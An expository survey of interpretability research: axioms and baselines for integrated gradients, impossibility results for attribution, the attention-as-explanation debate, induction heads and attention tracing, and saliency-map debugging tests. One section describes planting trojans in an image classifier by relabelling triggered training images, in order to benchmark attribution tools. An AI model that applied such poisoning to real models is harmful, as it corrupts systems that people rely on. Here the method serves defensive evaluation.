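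Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of Completeness, which had assumed more smoothness than a ReLU network has. They fixed the proof by assuming that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. This assumption fails for min(a, b) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The line runs along the function's crease, where the gradient doesn't exist, so integrated gradients is undefined.

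The claim about path methods failed for another reason. Friedman's theorem on cost sharing assumes that a project never gets cheaper when somebody asks for more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that neither assumption holds for neural networks, whose output can fall as a feature rises. Without these restrictions, the axioms also admit paths that double back.

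Such paths can give absurd scores. For ab, one such path goes once around the square, along the bottom, up the right side, back along the top and down the left side to (0, 0), and then goes along the bottom and up the right side again to stop at (1, 1). Changing a affects the output only on the move back along the top, where the product falls from 1 to 0, so a scores −1. b gains 1 each time the path goes up the right side, so it scores 2. The scores add up to 1, as Completeness requires, but a's score is negative even though raising a never lowers ab when b is positive.

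Lundstrom and colleagues excluded these cases with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. They proved that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom, Completeness, Linearity and the irrelevance part of Sensitivity are exactly the weighted averages of paths that never double back. They extended the result to ReLU networks under some conditions. The Shapley method is one of these averages, so the corrected theorem still allows both (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) for min(a, b).

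A user has to accept further axioms to single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives several sets that do so. One includes affine scale invariance, which requires that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius not change the scores. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and Symmetry. Another set requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. A further result is based on how a method divides credit for simple products. For *a*¹⁰⁰*b*, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives *a* 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley method gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the uneven split more equitable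 because the formula multiplies by *a* a hundred times.

These theorems are sound, but each singles out integrated gradients by adding a preference that a user may not share. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining a model, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Researchers continue to vary the design. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats integrated gradients as approximately one of many ways to weight the gradients along a path and looks for the best one.

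### The baseline input

The axioms don't determine the baseline, and the correct score depends on it. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0 because the function is flat between 1 and 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero output and also conveys a complete absence of signal. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because someone could take a photo of a microscope, perturb it imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero, and use the result as the baseline for an elephant. For photographs they suggest a black image, though they note that pure noise would also fit this description and that black may simply give cleaner pictures of edges. For text they replace each word with a list of zeros that does not correspond to any word.

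Black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, so a blackbird's plumage gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues list remedies others have tried, including averaging over a black and a white baseline, using training images as baselines, and blurring the photograph. All of them change the comparison and therefore the scores.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) isolated the baseline's effect. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, with pixel values from −1 to 0, by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights, and for each digit they have the same activations at every layer and the same output, so the explanation should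 not change either. For example, the function 2x at x = 1 becomes 2x + 2 at x = 0, and both output 2.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, darkest value as baseline | 2 | 2 |

The digit networks behaved in the same way. Plain gradient maps were identical for both networks, while gradient times input maps differed. Integrated gradients maps differed with a baseline of zero but not with the darkest pixel value as the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a pattern of checkered boxes, and the boxes appeared in the integrated gradients maps for both baselines. When they used a shift built from a hand-drawn cat, the map for a digit showed a cat, even though the network cancels the cat in its first layer.

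The problem comes from leaving the baseline unchanged. If the user adds the same cat to the baseline, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do all the scores, as affine scale invariance guarantees. The test therefore shows how much the formula relies on the user knowing which input means "nothing there", not that the formula contains an error. Kindermans and colleagues remark that anyone would notice a cat on a digit, but a similar mistake in a model of speech or text might go unnoticed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers report the baseline and four other choices that usually go unstated, including the path and what counts as a feature being present.

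### What complete and linear methods cannot answer

Once users have chosen a baseline and computed the scores, many want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. A rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a hospital asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024) that integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, cannot be relied on to answer such questions.

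Three functions of one feature show the problem. Each goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2.

| Function | Integrated gradients at 2, baseline 0 | Slope at 2 | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.05 |
| x − x²/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.9975 |
| 3x/2 − x²/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0.945 |

Suppose x is income and the output is a loan score. A small rise in income raises the loan score under the top function, barely changes it under the middle one and lowers it under the bottom one, yet the attribution is 1 in all three cases. Any method that satisfies Completeness gives this result, because when there is only one feature, its attribution has to equal the whole change in output. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) proved that when a model has many features but its output depends on only one, Completeness and the irrelevance part of Sensitivity together fix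 that feature's attribution at f(x) − f(x′). They consider these axioms too restrictive for this reason.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues holds under the following conditions.

- The method satisfies Completeness and a weak form of Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model as one feature moves within a fixed distance of its current value, and decides from the attribution scores at the current input alone.
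- The feature varies continuously and can go beyond that distance on both sides, and the baseline (a single input or a distribution of inputs) lies at least partly outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour nearby and continue in straight pieces farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Then, for any rule that the user applies to the scores, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1. A coin flip already reaches 1, with a rate of one half for each. The proof generalises the three functions above. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, one can bend the function between that region and the baseline until the total change produces that score.

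"No better than guessing" refers to the worst case, because Bilodeau and colleagues measure each rate on the model for which the user's rule does worst. The scores could therefore still be informative about most of the networks that people train. To address this gap, they first studied the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. For 20 inputs per data set, they checked whether they could tell from the scores which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all.

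SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular data, the plain gradient did much better. This agrees with another of their proofs, which shows that for small enough changes, the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods may not. On images, every method, including the gradient, was close to random guessing. The image result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because each feature was a single pixel and people who look at a saliency map usually care about regions.

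### The reply, and the uses that survive

A defender of integrated gradients can answer that its scores were never meant to predict the effects of small changes. Kindermans and colleagues likewise distinguish gradients from attribution methods, which divide up an output, as do Ancona and colleagues in their investment example. For each of the three functions above, 1 is the correct measure of how much the output changed because x went from 0 to 2.

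The reply is correct about the formula, but people who use the methods do draw the unjustified inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because a criterion that is either in force or not has only two values. The inference is still unsafe, since the effects of a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others can average out to zero. The reply also doesn't settle how to divide a change among several features, because integrated gradients and the Shapley method divide the same change in min(a, b) differently.

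Integrated gradients is most defensible when the user wants to explain the comparison with the baseline itself. An insurer might want to break down the difference between one customer's premium and a reference customer's, and Completeness ensures that the parts add up to that difference. The choice of path matters little if the model is close to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that, for such a model, any method with Completeness, Linearity and the irrelevance part of Sensitivity gives nearly the same scores as the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They add that these methods may inherit the known faults of gradient times input, including its resemblance to an edge detector.

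The scores can also suggest what to investigate by other means. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that screens molecules for drug discovery, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores although their neighbours differed. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions, the scores showed the name "charles" pushing the prediction towards a yes/no question, which a developer can check by substituting another name. In both cases the evidence comes from the follow-up, so it does not matter much whether the attribution was exactly right.

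This is less useful to an auditor looking for an unknown flaw. Integrated gradients uses only the gradients on the line between baseline and input, so a model that misbehaves on inputs far from that line gets the same map as one that does not. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient computations for an entire image. Because it needs so little computation, researchers later reused it in the search for circuits.

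## Attention weights as explanations

Unlike integrated gradients, attention weights require no extra computation, because the network calculates them while producing its output. Many language models of the 2010s gave each word in a text a weight, and researchers often coloured the words by weight to show why a model had given its answer. Three papers tested this practice in 2019. Alignment researchers later studied attention too, but they mostly tried to explain the weights rather than use them as explanations.

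### A weighted average over the text

A typical text classifier from this period passes the words through an encoder, which produces a list of numbers (a hidden state) for each position in the text. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, which goes through the text once in each direction and carries information along, so the hidden state at one word can depend on every other word. The attention layer scores each hidden state and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function known as the softmax. For a yes/no question, such as whether a film review is positive, the output is

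ŷ = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

where αₜ is the weight of position t, sₜ is the total that its hidden state would give if it had all the weight, and σ converts the total into a probability.

The attention weight αₜ measures only how much of a hidden state enters the average. The content of that hidden state is in sₜ, which the coloured text does not show. Because the weights add up to 1, they still look like shares of the credit. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote a 2016 paper's claim that attention provides "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and they admit that one of them had presented attention in similar terms.

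Suppose a review consists of the words "what a waste". The table gives the model's output for two sets of weights and two sets of values for s.

| Weights on "what", "a", "waste" | Output if s = (−4, −5, −4.6) | Output if s = (0, 0, −5.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

In the last column, each value depends only on its own word, and taking the weight off "waste" changes the answer completely. A BiLSTM can produce values like those in the middle column because it can carry the negative sentiment of "waste" to the neighbouring words, and the weights then hardly affect the answer.

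### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models to classify film reviews, tell hockey posts from baseball posts, recognise diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about short texts, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the size of the gradient at each word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the other on how much the output changed when the word was deleted (leave-one-out).

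They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and −1 if they order every pair differently. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 that they agree on 54%. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes in four of the tasks. SST contains sentences from film reviews, IMDb contains whole reviews, and the 20 Newsgroups task uses only the hockey and baseball posts.

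| Data set | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately, so the classifier averages individual words. The correlations are much higher with this encoder, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer assigns weights.

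In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. One film review contains the complaint "what a waste of time", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasised "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

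"Attention is not Explanation" then shuffled the weights of every test text 100 times, and for many texts the output barely moved even when one word had held most of the weight. It also searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that kept the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights often came close to its maximum of about 0.69. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words strongly indicate diabetes, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

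The argument of "Attention is not Explanation" runs as follows.

1. An attention map explains a prediction faithfully only if the words with high weights are responsible for it.
2. In that case, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
3. Very different weights should also lead to a different prediction. If they do not, the alternative map has as good a claim to be the explanation, and "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible.
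4. For BiLSTM models, the weights usually fail both requirements.
5. Attention maps of these models are therefore not faithful explanations.

Jain and Wallace saw possible gaps in premises 2 and 3. Gradients and deletion are not a ground truth. The attention layer might almost never produce the adversarial weights, and a prediction can have more than one sufficient explanation.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

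Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized premise 3. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and changed them separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and a search that can freely set 179 weights to preserve a single number will nearly always succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not refute it.

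Some of the adversarial examples are unimpressive. In one question-answering example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." and the question is where Sandra is. The search moved the attention weight from the second "garden" to the first, and the output changed by only 0.003, but both words give the same answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

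- Equal weights: they trained the same BiLSTM with every position weighted equally, to find out whether the task needed attention at all.
- Random seeds: they trained eight models from different random starting points, to measure how much attention weights vary without any adversary.
- A word-by-word model: they gave attention weights from a BiLSTM to a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and measured how well it performed with them.
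- A trained adversary: they trained a whole second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions while giving different attention weights, with a single set of parameters for all texts.

Equal weights only slightly lowered the model's performance on the two news data sets. On 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both data sets because attention cannot explain much if the model does not need it. The most striking correlations in the first paper, 0.08 and 0.13, are also weaker evidence as a result, because they came from 20 Newsgroups.

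On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable across training runs with different random seeds, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the adversarial weights no longer looked unusual.

The table gives the F1 scores for the other tests on the remaining data sets.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
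| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. With the adversary's weights, the word-by-word model did worse on SST and IMDb than with no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention layer learns something about which words matter during ordinary training, and that an adversary cannot easily reproduce what it learns.

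On all four data sets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could still train an adversarial model that performed as well as the original, with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 out of a maximum of 0.69. The differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested for the same change in output, but Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that even these differences should concern anyone who hopes to find one true explanation in the weights.

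Another limitation of the word-by-word test is that it measures whether the weights mark informative words, not whether they are faithful to the model. Suppose an adversary carries the signal from "waste" to the hidden state at "was" and puts its weight there. The weights correctly show which hidden state the adversary uses, but they are useless to a classifier that receives only the word "was". The object-location contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered in 2013 similarly rewarded maps that marked the object. Good performance on the word-by-word test suggests that the weights contain information about the task, but it cannot establish that they show how the BiLSTM reached its answer.

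### Removing the attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim than either of the other papers. They ignored the original words and tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the output. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. They set a hidden state's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and recorded whether the model's decision changed.

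In one kind of model, the last attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing one at random, but in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, so that any one of them is enough. As with max(a, b), removing a single input then shows little about what the inputs do together.

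They therefore removed items one by one until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. A good order should need few removals. Removing items in order of attention weight often beat a random order. Ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight worked better still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half the texts. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as the gradient or better.

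In these models the gradient for an item, like sₜ in the formula above, depends on what the item's hidden state contains and not on its attention weight. The result therefore suggests that the content of a hidden state often matters more than its weight. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient is specific to the chosen answer, while an item with a high attention weight can push towards a different answer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser definition of importance would count such an item as important.

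### Disagreement with gradients as evidence

The low correlation with gradients is the easiest of the three papers' findings to overrate. When two rankings disagree, at least one may be wrong, but the correlation does not identify which. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, and argued that agreement is not a valid test because it presupposes that one of the methods is nearly ideal. Two correct calculations can also rank the same inputs differently, as they did for the function 2a − b.

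Jain and Wallace found that, on nearly all their data sets, gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by about 0.2 on average. This makes it less likely that the low correlations with attention are only noise. It does not validate the gradient, because both methods measure how the output responds to a change in a word and may agree for that reason. Serrano and Smith's removal test is stronger evidence, since it compares the attention and gradient rankings by their effect on the model's decision.

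All three papers also dealt with a type of model that researchers have since largely abandoned. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention heads in every layer, each with its own weights. Serrano and Smith warned that these might behave differently.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed small transformers with one or two attention layers and no other processing layers. They split an attention head's work of carrying information between positions into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head looks. It computes a score for every pair of positions,

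score = xᵀ W_QK y

where x is the activation at the position that receives information, y is the activation at the position the head might look at, and W_QK is a fixed matrix of learned weights. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head moves and how this affects the prediction. An attention map shows only the result of the first part.

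Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the learned weights of one-layer models and found many errors that would be hard to see in an attention map. For example, a single head can use the word "keep" earlier in a text to raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The same head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit depends on "keep" and the current word, its OV circuit depends on "keep" and the next word, and no part depends on all three.

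To study the OV circuit separately, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights from one run and held them fixed in a second. In a one-layer attention-only model, this makes the output a linear function of the words. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the rest of the network in a similar way, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would also apply here if the analysis ended at this step. But Elhage and colleagues also analysed the QK circuit, which produces the weights.

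### Induction heads and ablation

In models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads they call induction heads, which form the second half of the two-head circuit that copies patterns. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A head in an earlier layer records at the position of "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next.

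This account makes testable predictions about the head's behaviour on any text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) tested heads on random sequences, where memorized phrases are no help. It scored each head on prefix matching, which means attending to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current word, and on copying, which means raising the probability of the word it attends to. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

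High scores show what a head does but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, researchers ablate the head, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the model gets at in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Olsson and colleagues found that ablating the induction heads removed most of this ability.

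Later experiments examined the attention pattern itself. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Blocking only the heads' attention to the matching positions reduced performance about as much as removing the heads completely. Jain and Wallace had looked for this kind of dependence on the attention pattern in premise 3 and mostly failed to find it.

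An ablation needs a comparison, because removing any part of a network may do some damage. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a group of attention heads that appear to help induction heads work out which pattern a sequence follows. Ablating these heads did much more harm than ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a less clear result for eight small open models. In all eight, the top induction head scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for prefix matching, while a random head would score about 0.01. The paper then compared the damage from ablating this head with the damage from ablating each of 24 random heads. Ablating the top head did clearly more damage in three models, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the non-attention block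 in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head. In one of the smallest models, the measure of in-context learning fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

A nearly perfect attention pattern therefore does not prove that the model depends on the head. The weak results for GPT-2 do not rule out this dependence either, because other heads may compensate when one is missing.

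### Explaining the attention pattern

Knowing that an attention head matters does not explain why it attended to particular tokens in a given prompt. Researchers at Anthropic traced a model's computation with attribution graphs, which show how internal features influence one another and the output, but they held the attention weights fixed to keep these influences linear. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed little more than that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) says that this is not a useful explanation.

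Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or latents, from a large dictionary. If x is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … and y is b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, where the u and v are latents and the a and b their strengths, the attention score becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + remaining terms

The remaining terms contain constants and the part of each activation that the autoencoder did not reproduce. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of latents, so a researcher can list the pairs that contributed most. For the second "Aunt", the relevant heads had high scores partly because a latent for names of aunts and uncles was active at "Sally".

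Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the latent only where it entered the QK calculation of the chosen heads, which made up roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They think they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

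The clearest advance over an attention map comes from a study of how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. In both cases, attention carries information from "banana" to the colour word, so a map summed over all heads could highlight "banana" both times without explaining either answer. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the QK calculation shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of that.

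The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. The softmax makes positions compete, so each position's weight also depends on the scores of all the others. Researchers still have to look for important negative effects by hand. On a multiple-choice question, the method showed that heads attended to the option where a "correct answer" latent was active, but errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction hid much of how that latent had become active. Kamath and colleagues expect heads to generally have additional roles on other prompts, although the heads from the banana question appeared to do a similar job when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

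### How far this answers the 2019 criticism

The later work concedes most of the case against attention maps. Alignment researchers do not treat a high weight as a measure of a word's importance, and Kamath and colleagues' complaint about "Sally" is close to Jain and Wallace's earlier one about "waste". They now ask what each head does instead of which words mattered, and so avoid the original dispute.

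The later experiments meet part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. When Kamath and colleagues changed a latent in the QK calculation, the head computed its new attention weights with its own learned parameters, and later layers could respond, whereas Jain and Wallace had written in new weights by hand. But the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku alter one prompt at a time, so unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary, they do not show that a mechanism holds across a whole data set.

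Premise 3 comes up again in a new form, because the terms for pairs of latents add up to the attention score whichever dictionary is used. Another sparse autoencoder could divide the same score among different latents, much as integrated gradients and the Shapley method divide the same output differently. An equivalent of Jain and Wallace's adversarial search would look for other latents that account for the score equally well and change the answer just as effectively. Kamath and colleagues' case studies test only the latents they had already identified.

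Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split up the QK calculation differently, into a few interpretable components that each raise the attention score when the two positions match. They still say the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular word.

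## Whether saliency maps help people find flaws in a model

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights, as the randomization tests require, and still not help the person looking at it. Researchers have tested whether maps help in two ways. Some plant a flaw in a model and check whether the maps mark it, or whether people who see the maps notice it. Others show people explanations of a model's outputs and ask them to predict its outputs on new inputs. Neither test needs a correct map for comparison, because the experimenters know what flaw they planted and can check predictions by running the model.

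### Sixteen methods and a pasted smiley face

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in an image classifier. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. For the test of saliency maps, the triggers were small pictures. For example, a smiley face pasted anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. To plant each trojan, the team pasted its trigger into one in every 3,000 training images, relabeled those images and trained the network a little further. The trigger covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 8% of the area.

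The team then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library on two networks, using 100 images that contained triggers. They compared each map with a mask that had a 1 at every trigger pixel and a 0 everywhere else. An edge detector, which Adebayo and colleagues had used as a comparison in 2018, provided a minimum standard. This test is an easy form of debugging, because the user already has images that set off the flaw.

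The results depended on the measure. An early version of the analysis used the L1 distance, the average absolute difference between map and mask, and added a blank map as a second comparison. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 method of covering parts of the image, consistently beat the blank map.

A distance measure favours blank maps when the trigger is small, so losing to a blank map is weaker evidence against a saliency map than it seems. The table shows three invented maps for a trigger that covers 8% of the image.

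| Map | L1 distance from the mask (lower is better) | Correlation with the mask (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.08 | undefined |
| 0.5 on the trigger, 0.1 everywhere else | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 everywhere else | just under 0.08 | 0.01 |

Anyone would see the trigger in the map that scores 0.5 there and 0.1 elsewhere. It does worse than the blank map because small errors on 92% of the pixels outweigh the improvement on the trigger. Casper made a similar caveat at the time, that a map can be informative without covering exactly the trigger. But Casper also thought that a blank map was a weak baseline, since highlighting a single correct pixel is enough to beat it.

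The final version of the paper uses correlation instead of L1 distance, and has no blank map. Most methods struggled to beat even the edge detector on this measure, probably because L1 distance had given them better scores for being faint. Occlusion was again the only method that beat it consistently, though five others did modestly better than it on average. These six methods included five of the six that alter the input and rerun the network, but only one of the ten gradient-based methods, the plain gradient.

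Occlusion may have done well partly because covering a square region is a good way to find a square trigger. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Scoring maps against the trigger's mask can also be misleading. One of their triggers, a green star, makes the model label a photograph "orangutan" only if the photograph also shows a wallet. A faithful map would give the wallet some of the credit, which would be scored as an error.

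Casper and colleagues doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool, but they expect real debugging to be harder because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had also warned that results from current tests might not transfer to real cases.

### Dogs in bamboo forests

A saliency map's correlation with a mask does not show how a person would interpret the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, evaluated maps with both masks and human participants. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network classified 97% of them as the matching animal, so it had learned to use the background.

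On SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomization tests, the maps from 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a mask of the background. Adebayo and colleagues also report scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a second mask, but they made that mask partly from each method's own map of the empty background, so some of the similarity was guaranteed. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, scored only 0.075 against the plain mask and 0.98 against the second.

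The maps did not reveal wrong training labels. When the team flipped 10% of the labels, a mislabelled image got nearly the same map as it did from a network trained with the correct label, with structural similarity (SSIM) values from 0.73 to 0.99. The maps may still have been faithful, because a map shows where the evidence is in an image but not which class the network treats it as evidence for. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still base that label on the pixels that show the dog.

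In the human study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps from one of three methods. They then rated whether the company should sell the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
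|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, but mostly because its predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without any maps. The model that relied on backgrounds is the more informative case, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, and its predictions showed little sign of the flaw. Most participants reported that the map did not highlight what they had expected, and they lowered their ratings with two of the methods, but some still recommended the model.

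Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that can mark a flaw may still not help people make reliable decisions. The ratings for the background model suggest that the maps helped somewhat, but the study had no group that saw only the predictions, so it cannot show how much. The participants also knew what dogs look like, and people judging a model in an unfamiliar field might rely more on the maps or be less able to tell that a map looks wrong.

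### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

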